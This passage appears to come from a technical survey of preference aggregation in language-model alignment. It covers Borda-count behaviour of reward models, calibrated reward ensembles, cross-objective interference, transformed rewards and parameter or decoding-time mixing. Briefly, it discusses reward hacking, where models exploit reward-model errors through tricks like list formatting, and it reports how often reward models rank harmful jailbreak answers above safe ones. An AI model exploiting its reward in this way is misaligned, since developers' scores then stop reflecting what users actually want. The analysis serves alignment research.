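| DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | 54.1% | 30.6% | 80.2% |
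| SPL, temperature 1.1 | 58.3% | 29.2% | 81.1% |
| SPL, temperature 1.2 | 43.1% | 31.9% | 74.4% |

SPL helped on hard problems, but at a different temperature on each dataset, and one of the two settings did worse than plain DPO on GSM8K. With only 200 problems sampled from each dataset, a gap of four points could easily be chance. Variety also lowered accuracy when the model got only one attempt. On medium GSM8K problems, DPO was right 9.0% of the time, compared with 5.8% for SPL at 1.1.

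These temperatures are far below what proportional representation would need. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula requires a temperature of 10 to turn a 60–40 public into a 60–40 policy. At a temperature of 2, the majority's answer still gets 88%, and at 1.2 it gets 97%. Slocum and colleagues trained models at temperatures up to 11, but found that quality fell and that the best results came at intermediate temperatures. On statements from a political questionnaire, SPL at a temperature of 2 gave a wider spread of agreement and disagreement than DPO, but they did not compare that spread with the opinions of any actual population.

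### A lopsided reference policy

In an earlier analysis, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the reference policy. When $\beta=1$, the trained policy's odds are the public's odds multiplied by the reference's, so an even reference would reproduce people's preferences exactly. If the public prefers A by 60 to 40 but the reference favours B by 99 to 1, the trained policy produces A only 1.5% of the time. They call the extreme case *preference collapse*.

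Here the majority is underrepresented, whereas a small $\beta$ with an even reference underrepresents the minority. No single value of $\beta$ fixes both. An appendix to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* states that a smaller $\beta$ makes the bias more severe, which is true for an even reference. But with the 99-to-1 reference, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises A's share from 1.5% to 37%, much closer to the majority's 60%.

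Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of answers from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policy's relative preference between the two answers was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length causes the extreme preferences. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of about one half, ten extra tokens make a text about a thousand times less likely.

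This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it is about particular texts, while people's preferences are mostly about kinds of answer. Any one wording of a long answer recommending tea may be a thousand times less likely than a short answer recommending coffee. But if there are a thousand equally likely ways to word the long answer, the model recommends tea as often as coffee.

To remove the reference's influence, Xiao and colleagues look for a bonus $R(\pi(y))$ that, when added to the reward, makes the optimum exactly $\pi(y)=e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$. Maximising $\sum_i\pi_i\,(r_i+R(\pi_i))$ with probabilities that add up to 1 requires

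$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)=\text{const}.$$

At the desired optimum $r_i$ equals $\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. The terms in $R$ are the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so this derivative must equal $-\log\pi$ plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The last two terms have the same expected value for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is optimal. The remaining objective has an entropy coefficient of 1 and no reference policy, which makes it SPL with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$.

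On real text, this *matching regulariser* failed badly at first. Perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability of a token, rose to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, so even if each has a low reward and therefore a tiny probability, together they can account for most of the probability.

The researchers therefore used a conditional version. It applies the matching regulariser to answers whose probability under the reference meets a threshold, and a penalty relative to the reference to the rest. To test it, they generated two answers to each prompt and measured the KL divergence between the policy's preference and the reward model's. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For comparison, a policy that was certain of one answer whenever the reward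 model was indifferent would have a divergence of 0.69.

It's unclear that matching caused the improvement. OPT-1.3B's figure of 0.68 came from a threshold of 0.5, and at most two answers can have a reference probability that high, because probabilities add up to 1. The theorem guarantees matching only among answers above the threshold, so its guarantee covers no more than those two. The same limit applies if the threshold works token by token. In that run, the average output also grew from 110 to 229 tokens, and its entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.71, although the regulariser is meant to encourage diversity.

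### Pooled comparisons on the interval

The fitted reward can reproduce the split of opinion when there are only two answers, but usually not when outputs range over the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose half the people want 0, half want 1, and everyone always picks the output closer to their own ideal. In any comparison, half choose the shorter answer and half the longer one. The fitted reward is then constant, and the policy stays at the reference for every $\beta$. Averaging quadratic rewards for the same people would instead give a reward that peaks at 1/2.

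Now suppose 60% want 1. The longer answer wins 60% of the time in every comparison, whether the two lengths are 0 and 1 or 0.50 and 0.51. No reward function can reproduce this, because the Bradley–Terry model requires small reward gaps to add up to large ones. If the pairs are drawn evenly from the whole interval, the best fit is nearly a straight line that rises by 0.82 from 0 to 1. It wrongly predicts that 69% prefer 1 to 0 and that people split almost evenly between nearby lengths. The fitted reward is highest at 1, so with $\beta=0.01$ and a uniform reference, the mean output is 0.99, whereas averaging quadratic rewards centres the policy on 0.6.

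When annotators make mistakes, the fitted reward favours the compromise again. Suppose each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own quadratic reward, so they often choose wrongly when two outputs have similar rewards. In a comparison between 1/2 and 0, people who want 0 lose 0.25 by choosing 1/2, and they choose it 44% of the time. People who want 1 gain 0.75, and they choose it 68% of the time. If the two groups are equal in size, 1/2 wins about 56% of comparisons, because the group with more at stake makes fewer mistakes. The fitted reward is then about 0.24 higher at 1/2 than at either end, close to the 0.25 difference we get by averaging the two groups' rewards.

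The agreement depends on how noisy the labels are. For small reward gaps, the probability of choosing an output rises almost in proportion to the gap, so pooling choices is nearly the same as averaging rewards. For large gaps, the probability is close to 1, so it can't rise much further. The table multiplies everyone's reward by a constant, which has the same effect as making the labels less noisy.

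| Rewards multiplied by | 1/2 beats 0, equal groups | Best output if 60% want 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.91 |
| no mistakes at all | 50% | 1 |

Averaging the rewards would give 0.60 in every row. So training annotators to be more consistent moves the model from a compromise towards majority rule, even if nobody's preferences change.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain all of these results with one theorem. They call anything that affects a comparison but that the reward model doesn't see *hidden context*. It may be who the annotator was, which instructions they had, or a random slip. Define the *Borda count* of an output as the average probability that it wins against the other outputs:

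$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}P(a\text{ beats }b),$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs. The theorem states that a reward function fitted to comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks outputs in the order of their Borda counts. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Write $\hat r$ for the fitted reward and $\sigma$ for the logistic function. Setting the derivative of the fitting loss with respect to $\hat r(a)$ to zero gives

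$$\sum_b\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_bP(a\text{ beats }b).$$

The fit therefore matches each output's average win rate even when it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side increases with $\hat r(a)$ and is the same function for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count has a higher fitted reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps the rewards finite and leaves the ranking unchanged.

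If people rank outputs without mistakes, each person's contribution to an output's Borda count is the share of outputs they rank below it. On the interval, that share is $y$ for someone who wants 1 and $1-y$ for someone who wants 0, so it is linear in $y$ whatever the shape of their reward. The total for a 60–40 split is $0.4+0.2y$, which is highest at 1.

No fitting method could recover the average reward from such data, because in this example straight-line, quadratic and narrow-peaked rewards all lead to identical comparisons but have different averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover even the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it gets.

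The fitted ranking does agree with average utility when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every output's utility. This assumption describes random slips better than disagreement. Someone who likes an answer of length 0.9 usually likes one of length 0.95 too, so their deviations from the average aren't independent.

Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can badly hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Mentioning the grant would annoy the majority only slightly and would be very valuable to the minority, but the fitted reward is lower for answers that mention it than for answers that leave it out.

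Borda count and majority rule can pick different outputs, though. Suppose 60% of people want 1 and 40% want 1/2, and nobody makes mistakes. The output 1 beats every other output with a 60% majority, but its Borda count is only 0.6, because the people who want 1/2 rank it last, level with 0. The output 1/2 has a Borda count of 0.7, because 40% of people rank it first and the other 60% prefer it to every output shorter than 1/2, which is half the interval. The fitted reward is therefore highest at 1/2, even though it uses no information about how strong people's preferences are.

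But this compromise depends on outputs nobody wants. If the developers collect only comparisons between lengths from 1/2 to 1, the Borda count of 1/2 drops to 0.4 and the fitted reward is highest at 1. Comparison pairs often come from the starting model, so a model that never writes short answers can change which long answer gets the highest reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the same example, the people who want 1 could pretend to prefer very short answers to middling ones. If they rank the outputs farthest from 1/2 highest, and put 1 just ahead of 0, then 1 wins.

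### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on an example they constructed, in which each output is a number $a$ on an interval. Below 0.8, an output is worth $a$ to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth either $2a$ or nothing, each with probability one half, so the average utility is still $a$. The Borda count rises to 0.9 as $a$ approaches 0.8, then drops to 0.45 at 0.8. The learned rewards followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average utility.

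They then trained reward models on chat data in which annotators judged half of the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. For each model, they measured how often it scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness, 3.7% for the one trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer, with an accuracy of 49.5%, while the combined model reached 68.2%.

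Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. It left 47% of the variation unexplained on the combined data, compared with 11% and 23% on the separate halves, so it detected that the labels mixed two standards. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the better variant, with an accuracy of 66.2%. These figures are for reward models choosing between given answers, and the experiment did not train a chatbot on those models.

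A cautious score like this works when everybody can accept the same answer, which may be true of a refusal to help with a crime. On the interval, it would again favour the middle, much as maximin does.

### Several reward functions that vote

Another remedy keeps the disagreement instead of condensing it into one score. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. Each function votes for whichever answer it scores higher. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of votes for one answer equals the share of people who prefer it. Write $\hat p$ for the first share and $p$ for the second. The set is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if

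$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and over pairs of answers from the starting model. Developers then train a separate policy on each reward function.

For the 60–40 public on the interval, two functions are enough, one that rises with length and has weight 0.6, and one that falls and has weight 0.4. At small $\beta$ their policies write answers close to 1 and close to 0. Developers can show people both answers, let each person choose a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Random draws give the mixture that a single fitted reward never produced. (Halpern and colleagues also suggest merging the answers into one consensus statement, which would restore the compromise.)

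Unlike the clustering step in MaxMin-RLHF, the method doesn't require records of which annotator made which comparison, but it does require the vote counts. Developers often replace several annotators' votes with the majority's choice, which on the interval would make a 60–40 public look unanimous.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the exact split on every pair is known. For an approximate set, Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. We can see why by drawing $k$ people at random and using their preferences as the reward functions. The expected squared error on a pair is then $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five people therefore give $\varepsilon=0.01$, a typical error of 10 percentage points, regardless of how large the public is or how many answers there are.

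Another theorem shows that developers can remove extreme views, meaning reward functions that disagree with people unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee is weak at realistic values. For a tolerance factor $b$, a function counts as an outlier if its disagreement rate exceeds $b$ times the lowest achievable rate plus $(b+1)\sqrt\varepsilon$. Of the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used, the one with the most agreement had an average majority of 84%, so the lowest achievable rate is at least 16%. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $b=5$, the threshold is then at least 1.4. A disagreement rate can't exceed 1, so no function could be an outlier.

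Since an exact search is impractical, they build the set one function at a time. The first reward model learns the observed vote shares. Each later one learns what the previous ones got wrong, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights. They fitted eight models, starting from Llama-3-8B, to each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
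| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The votes in PersonalLLM are scores from other models, not from people. On prompts held out from training, sets of two to four reward models were better calibrated than any single reward function could be, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

The comparison is an easier test for several functions than it sounds, because it treats a single function's preference on each pair as all or nothing. On a pair that splits 60–40, a single function does best by matching the majority, for a squared error of 0.16. Two equally weighted functions that prefer different outputs have an error of 0.01. A single Bradley–Terry model could also do well on that pair if its predicted probability of 60% were used instead of an all-or-nothing preference. The case for several functions is stronger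 when there are many outputs, as on the interval, where no single reward can reproduce a constant 60–40 split.

The researchers also checked whether the functions in each set differed. They generated 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts and compared how the functions ranked them. The rankings differed clearly, though less on Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset. The researchers picked each function's highest-scoring answer instead of training a separate policy for each function, so the experiments don't show how eight fine-tuned models would behave.

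Reward functions can be perfectly calibrated and still misrepresent what people want most. In the public that splits evenly between 0 and 1, every comparison is a tie, so any reward function paired with its exact opposite, at equal weights, is perfectly calibrated. If one function in the pair is highest at 1/2 and the other is lowest there, their policies would produce a middling answer half the time, although nobody's first choice is 1/2. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot determine how many people rank a given answer first. To find out, developers would have to ask annotators for their favourite among several answers. On the interval, three options would be enough. If offered 0, 1/2 and 1, nobody in this public would pick 1/2.

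## Language models trained on several separate rewards

Developers can use a separate reward for each quality and add the rewards up, instead of fitting one reward model to everything. We could compute the exact optimum of such a sum on the unit interval. With a language model, researchers have to train it and look at what it writes, and training may stop well short of the optimum.

A language model trained on a weighted sum of rewards can produce a recognisable compromise between them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained Llama-2-7B on weighted sums of a harmlessness reward and a helpfulness reward, with the weights stated in the prompt. They asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed game animals and praised hunting as exciting. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. With equal weights,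 it listed the animals and advised checking local laws and getting the proper licences.

Many people would call the middle answer the best of the three. The researchers picked this single example and do not give the answers' scores, so we can't check that the middle one has the highest sum.

### Rewards that fall during training

Larger experiments often ended differently. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang trained nine language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two or three rewards at a time. They define *cross-objective interference* as one reward falling from its peak while another improves. The fall must exceed both the noise and 15% of the reward's range.

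The main task was MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with three yes-or-no rewards. Accuracy requires the right final answer. Clarity requires a marked final answer and visible steps. Conciseness requires a response shorter than the model's average so far in training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on each reward alone and on an equally weighted sum.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Mean length in tokens |
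|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 113 |

(Conciseness starts at 1 by definition. Each run measures it against its own past answers, so the conciseness scores of different runs are not comparable.)

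Under training on the summed rewards, accuracy rose to about 0.50 and then fell by 0.14, while clarity and conciseness ended close to 1. Under training on accuracy alone, accuracy fell only 0.06 from its peak, so the instability of reinforcement learning explains less than half of the 0.14 drop.

Lu and Jiang tried ten methods of combining the rewards, including one of their own, on each of three models. The rewards interfered with each other in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the reward that fell each time. Eighteen of those runs used Qwen2.5 models. The other used the newer Qwen3-1.7B, on which only the plain weighted sum caused interference. Results also differed between larger models. Ministral-8B's accuracy on algebra problems fell from 0.74 to 0.51 as its answers shrank to about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B's answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to about 650, but its accuracy on the same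 problems rose from 0.49 to 0.95.

XSum, a summarisation task, is the clearest case of one reward falling while the sum rises. The three rewards were conciseness, coverage (how much of a reference summary the model reproduces) and faithfulness (how much of the model's summary appears in the reference). The model's summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05, but faithfulness rose from 0.16 to 0.79, and the sum of the three rewards rose from 1.40 to 1.79.

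In these results on mathematics and summarisation, training neglected one reward rather than settling on a compromise output. The MATH-500 rewards hardly conflict in the sense used so far, because a short, orderly answer with the right number scores 1 on all of them. Nearly every problem has such an answer, but a small model often can't find the right number without working it out at length. Similarly, a copy of the reference summary would score perfectly on both coverage and faithfulness, but the model has never seen it. A model that can't reliably predict what the reference contains can raise its faithfulness score by writing only a few safe words. In both tasks, the rewards conflict because the model often can't produce an output that scores well on all of them, so the conflict may shrink as models improve.

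The conciseness reward probably makes matters worse. Its threshold falls as the model's answers get shorter, so an answer that was short enough early in training may be too long later. Both rewards on the interval had fixed targets.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the equally weighted sum produced something closer to a compromise. The final average rewards were 0.69 for constraint following, 0.90 for conciseness and 0.72 for helpfulness, which was measured by counting words up to 150. These averages could come from a model that always writes about 107 words or from one that alternates between long and short answers.

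The equal-weight run on IFEval also didn't reach the highest equal-weight average. It averaged 0.77, while a run with 55% of the weight on helpfulness ended at 0.99, 0.61 and 0.96, an average of 0.85. The helpfulness-weighted run still averages higher when conciseness is left out. Unless the KL penalty accounts for the difference, the equal-weight run stopped short of its optimum, so the formula for the tilted distribution doesn't predict its output.

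### Why a reward falls

Lu and Jiang's explanation starts with a small training step. Let $s$ be the weighted sum of the rewards. A step of size $\eta$ with a KL penalty changes the current policy $p$ to one proportional to $p\,e^{\eta s}$. For small $\eta$, this is roughly $p\,\big(1+\eta\,(s-\mathbb{E}[s])\big)$, so the expected value of reward $m$ changes by

$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\eta\sum_j\lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j),$$

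where $\lambda_j$ is the weight on reward $j$. A reward rises if the answers that score well on it also tend to have a high total. If its covariance with the total is negative, it falls.

On the interval with quadratic rewards and equal weights, this rule shows that a reward can fall as part of an ordinary compromise. Starting from a uniform policy, both rewards have a covariance of 1/180 with the sum, so both improve as the policy concentrates around 1/2. Starting from a narrow policy around 0.2, training again moves the policy towards 1/2, but $r_1$ now has a negative covariance with the sum and falls. Lu and Jiang's definition would count this as interference, even though training is increasing the weighted sum as intended. We have to look at the final values of the rewards to distinguish compromise from neglect.

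The rule worked well on IFEval, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. It worked badly on MATH-500, where fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for any reward but accuracy still fell far below its peak. Lu and Jiang say this is because the rule describes only one update. But many updates with positive covariance should add up to a rise, so something the rule leaves out must cause the fall. One possible cause is that all prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that shortens the answer to an easy problem may also shorten the answer to a hard one.

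To explain the differences between models, Lu and Jiang derive conditions under which training on the sum converges to its optimum. The conditions are more likely to hold if the model already gives the best answer a substantial probability. That would fit Qwen3's better results, but checking the conditions for a real model would take too much computation.

### Changing the weights during training

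Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, keeps a running average of each reward's covariance with the training signal. If that average is $\delta$ below a target, COVER multiplies the reward's weight by $e^{\eta_\lambda\delta}$, where $\eta_\lambda$ is a learning rate. It never lowers a weight, but raising one reduces the other rewards' shares of the total weight.

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
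|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The covariance for accuracy normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16. Targets within that range made no clear difference. The covariance never reached higher targets, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. With those targets, it worked as a schedule that steadily moved weight to accuracy, which improved accuracy but made responses less concise. A run with the accuracy weight fixed at a high value would show whether the schedule matters. On IFEval, where Lu and Jiang did compare COVER with its own average weights held fixed, COVER scored higher on constraint following (0.71 against 0.68) and lower on helpfulness (0.73 against 0.76).

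COVER also did not stop coverage from falling on XSum. Coverage lost almost half its value within ten steps, and by then its share of the weight had risen only from 33% to 35%.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) had earlier proposed adjusting the weights throughout training, and reported consistently better trade-offs than fixed weights in fewer steps. Lu and Jiang's comparison on MATH-500 does not support this, since dynamic weighting ended with an accuracy of 0.361 and the plain sum with 0.359.

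### When one answer has to meet every requirement

A compromise is easier to defend when the rewards are requirements on a single answer than when they represent people who want different things. For example, the answer to a patient's question needs to be both accurate and safe. Nobody would want a model that met only one of these requirements in each answer. Developers want an answer that is acceptable on both counts, even if another answer would be more informative or more cautious.

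A plain sum doesn't reliably select an answer that does well on every reward, because a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a sum treats safety as exchangeable with helpfulness, so enough helpfulness can outweigh a severe safety violation.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each reward first. For each prompt and each quality, they choose a reference answer and call another answer "good" if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i(y)-r_i^{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They train on the sum of the logarithms,

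$$u(y)=\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_i(y)-r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

If people's judgements of each quality are independent given the answer, the probabilities multiply, so $u(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect. Adding the transformed rewards therefore works like a logical AND. The tilted distribution is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{all good})^{1/\beta}$.

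Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards both total 4.39 above the references, so ordinary training favours neither. However, the first answer has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities, compared with 45% for the second. Training with the transformed rewards multiplies the odds in favour of the balanced answer by 1.8 at $\beta=1$ and by about 395 at $\beta=0.1$.

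The transformation also reduces the effect of raising a reward that is already high. At $\beta=1$, raising an answer's chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds that the model produces it by 10 under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one. Wang and colleagues expected this to reduce *reward hacking*, where a model exploits errors in the reward model. Their models relied less on two known tricks, writing everything as a list and telling people to consult a professional.

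The AND still allows a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. An answer that is certain to be helpful and has a 25% chance of being harmless scores the same as one with a 50% chance of each. Developers who never want to trade safety for helpfulness need a hard constraint.

On the interval, the transformation can create a compromise where there wasn't one. Take the linear rewards that cancelled at equal weights and multiply them by 10, so that $r_1=10(1-y)$ and $r_2=10y$. Let $a$ be the longest answer that counts as good for the side that wants short answers, and $b$ the shortest that counts as good for the other side. The transformed sum is

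$$\log\sigma\big(10(a-y)\big)+\log\sigma\big(10(y-b)\big),$$

which is highest halfway between $a$ and $b$. If both references are at 1/2, the total is −1.4 in the middle and −5.0 at either end. The references now do the job of the weights. If the side that wants long answers accepts anything above 0.3, the best output moves to 0.4.

When the peaks are narrow, no answer is good for both sides, and the transformation can't create one. If each peak has a height of 10 and a width of 0.1, and the references are at half height, the total is about −5 at either end, where one side is satisfied, and about −10 in the middle, where neither is. The policy's outputs therefore stay at the two ends.

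Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model, which they hadn't used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. For comparison, they tried plain weighted sums with nine different weights and kept the best.

The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model, both with reinforcement learning and when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers. It also gave individual answers more similar scores on the two rewards, whereas the plain sum often produced a high score on one and a low score on the other. The advantage was already visible close to the starting model, where reward hacking is rare, so the logical AND probably accounts for some of it. However, the test favours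 the method because a win is also defined by an AND.

Wang and colleagues found that using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using raw rewards. As with maximin, a Bradley–Terry reward has no natural zero, so somebody has to set the reference by deciding what counts as good enough.

### Updates that improve every reward

Another group of methods tries to avoid trade-offs by looking for a change to the model that improves all the rewards at once. The best known is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), from 2009. For two rewards with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, it finds the $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that makes

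$$d=\alpha g_1+(1-\alpha)g_2$$

as short as possible. If $d$ isn't zero, a small step along $d$ raises both rewards. If $d$ is zero, no direction improves both to first order, and the method stops.

On the quadratic interval, the method stops immediately. For a single output $y$, the gradients are $g_1=-2y$ and $g_2=2(1-y)$, which point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 1. They cancel exactly when $\alpha=1-y$, which puts a weight of $y$ on $r_2$. The method finds these weights, for which $y$ is already the best output, so the model keeps whatever length it started with.

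A policy with some spread does have room to improve, but not in a way that helps. Suppose the outputs have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and training can change either. The expected rewards are $-(m^2+v)$ and $-((1-m)^2+v)$, so the gradients with respect to $(m,v)$ are

$$g_1=(-2m,\,-1),\qquad g_2=(2(1-m),\,-1).$$

The shortest combination is $(0,-1)$, so the method shrinks the variance without changing the mean. A model that starts with a mean output of 0.2 ends up always outputting exactly 0.2. Without a KL penalty, a weighted sum would also end in a single output, but the developers would have chosen which one.

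When the rewards can improve together, following an update direction that improves every reward ought to help, and on IFEval it partly did. MGDA raised helpfulness to 1.00 and constraint following from about 0.50 to 0.54, with conciseness at 0.96, but the plain sum raised constraint following to 0.69. On MATH-500, MGDA's accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method in Lu and Jiang's comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

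The formula for $\alpha$ suggests why. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the gradients, which became nearly perpendicular during training. For perpendicular gradients, the shortest combination gives each reward a weight inversely proportional to the squared length of its gradient. Once clarity is close to 1, its gradient becomes small. If it's a tenth as long as the gradient for accuracy, clarity gets 99% of the weight. The method may thus have put most of the weight on a reward that could hardly increase, while noise and the larger steps of real training reduced accuracy.

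The same measurements suggest that gradient conflict is a poor predictor of interference. The angles between gradients were rarely obtuse, even in the models whose accuracy fell.

### The cost of fixing the weights early

COVER, MGDA and the plain sum each produce one policy for everybody. The alternative is to leave the weights open until someone uses the model. The economist Joshua Gans argues for this in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. The discussion of quadratic rewards mentioned this paper's theorem on policies trained for the wrong weights. The full theorem covers users whose weights are uncertain, and compares the trained policy with a chooser who learns each user's weights before picking the best answer from a finite list. If a different answer is best for some users, the chooser does strictly better on average, provided $\beta$ is small enough.

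The theorem is weak, since nobody does worse by choosing from a full list with full information. It doesn't measure the loss, but the quadratic interval example does. Each person's loss there is the squared gap between their weight and the trained one, so the best fixed output is the mean of people's weights, and the average loss is the variance of those weights. If half the users have a weight of 0.2 and half have 0.8, the best fixed output is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.09.

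Real systems can't list every answer, but they can sample a few and pick the best for the user at hand. Suppose the untrained model writes answers of uniformly random length. For a user with a weight of 0.8, the better of two samples has an average loss of 0.072, compared with 0.09 for a fixed answer at 1/2. With four samples, the average loss of the best one falls to 0.022. Real answers vary in many more ways than length, so finding a good one would usually take far more samples. Gans accepts that training the preferences into the model can be better when sampling is too slow or expensive.

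*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) applies a similar argument to prompts. It proves that fixed weights leave a gap that grows with their average squared distance from the best weights for each prompt, and it trains a model to predict those best weights from the prompt. This makes sense if a medical question always calls for more caution than a request for a poem, but two users who send the same prompt and want different things get the same weights.

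### Combining models after training

In 2023, Ramé and colleagues proposed *rewarded soups*. Developers train a separate copy of a model on each reward, all from the same starting point. When a user supplies weights for the rewards, the developers average the copies' parameters in those proportions and run the result as one model.

Averaging the copies' parameters into a soup works in theory if each answer's log-probability changes linearly with the parameters in the region between the copies. Averaging the parameters then also averages the log-probabilities, which is geometric pooling. The soup therefore reproduces the optimum for the weighted sum, and tends to give compromise outputs rather than a mixture of the copies' outputs.

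The linear assumption becomes less plausible as the copies move apart. A later version, Bone Soups, trains each copy on an unequally weighted combination of the rewards instead of on one reward. On the quadratic interval at $\beta=0.01$, copies trained with weights of 0 and 1 each have a density at the output 1/2 that is $e^{-25}$ times their peak density. For copies trained with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the factor is $e^{-4}$, so both are much more likely to produce outputs near 1/2.

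Multi-objective decoding, Shi and colleagues' method, combines the trained models' predictions for each next token. Lee and colleagues describe it in one place as interpolating logits and in another as mixing next-token distributions. These are different operations, because averaging logits is geometric pooling, while averaging probabilities gives a mixture for that token. Shi and colleagues' derivation supports averaging logits.

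Pooling tokens can give very different results from pooling whole answers, a difference that Shi and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose an answer can open with a recommendation or a neutral list of options, and two policies each use each opening half the time. When they open with a recommendation, one policy picks tea 99% of the time and the other picks coffee 99% of the time. When they open with the list, both write the same thing.

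Pooling whole answers with equal weights produces the list 83% of the time, because each recommendation is very unlikely under one of the policies. Pooling token by token produces the list only half the time and otherwise recommends tea or coffee with equal probability, just as an even mixture of the two policies would. The policies agree at the opening, so pooling changes nothing there, and it can't account for the disagreement that comes later. Multi-objective decoding can therefore miss the compromise it should produce in theory, and it also has to run every model at every token.

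*MATO* (2026) changes the weights while the model is writing. It estimates how well the partial answer satisfies each preference and raises the weights of those that are behind, but limits how far the weights can move from the user's own. This resembles maximin applied within each answer. In the earlier prize example, maximin on expected rewards led to a lottery. Balancing each answer separately instead favours answers in the middle, even for a user who asked for something nearer one end.

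### One model that takes the weights as input

Developers can train a single model on many different reward weights instead of combining separate models afterwards. Conditional Language Policy, from 2024, keeps several copies of some of the model's parameters and combines them according to the reward weights, much as a model soup does, but it trains the combinations themselves, using weights drawn at random. Its developers also tried stating the weights in the prompt, and the results depended heavily on which weights they used in training.

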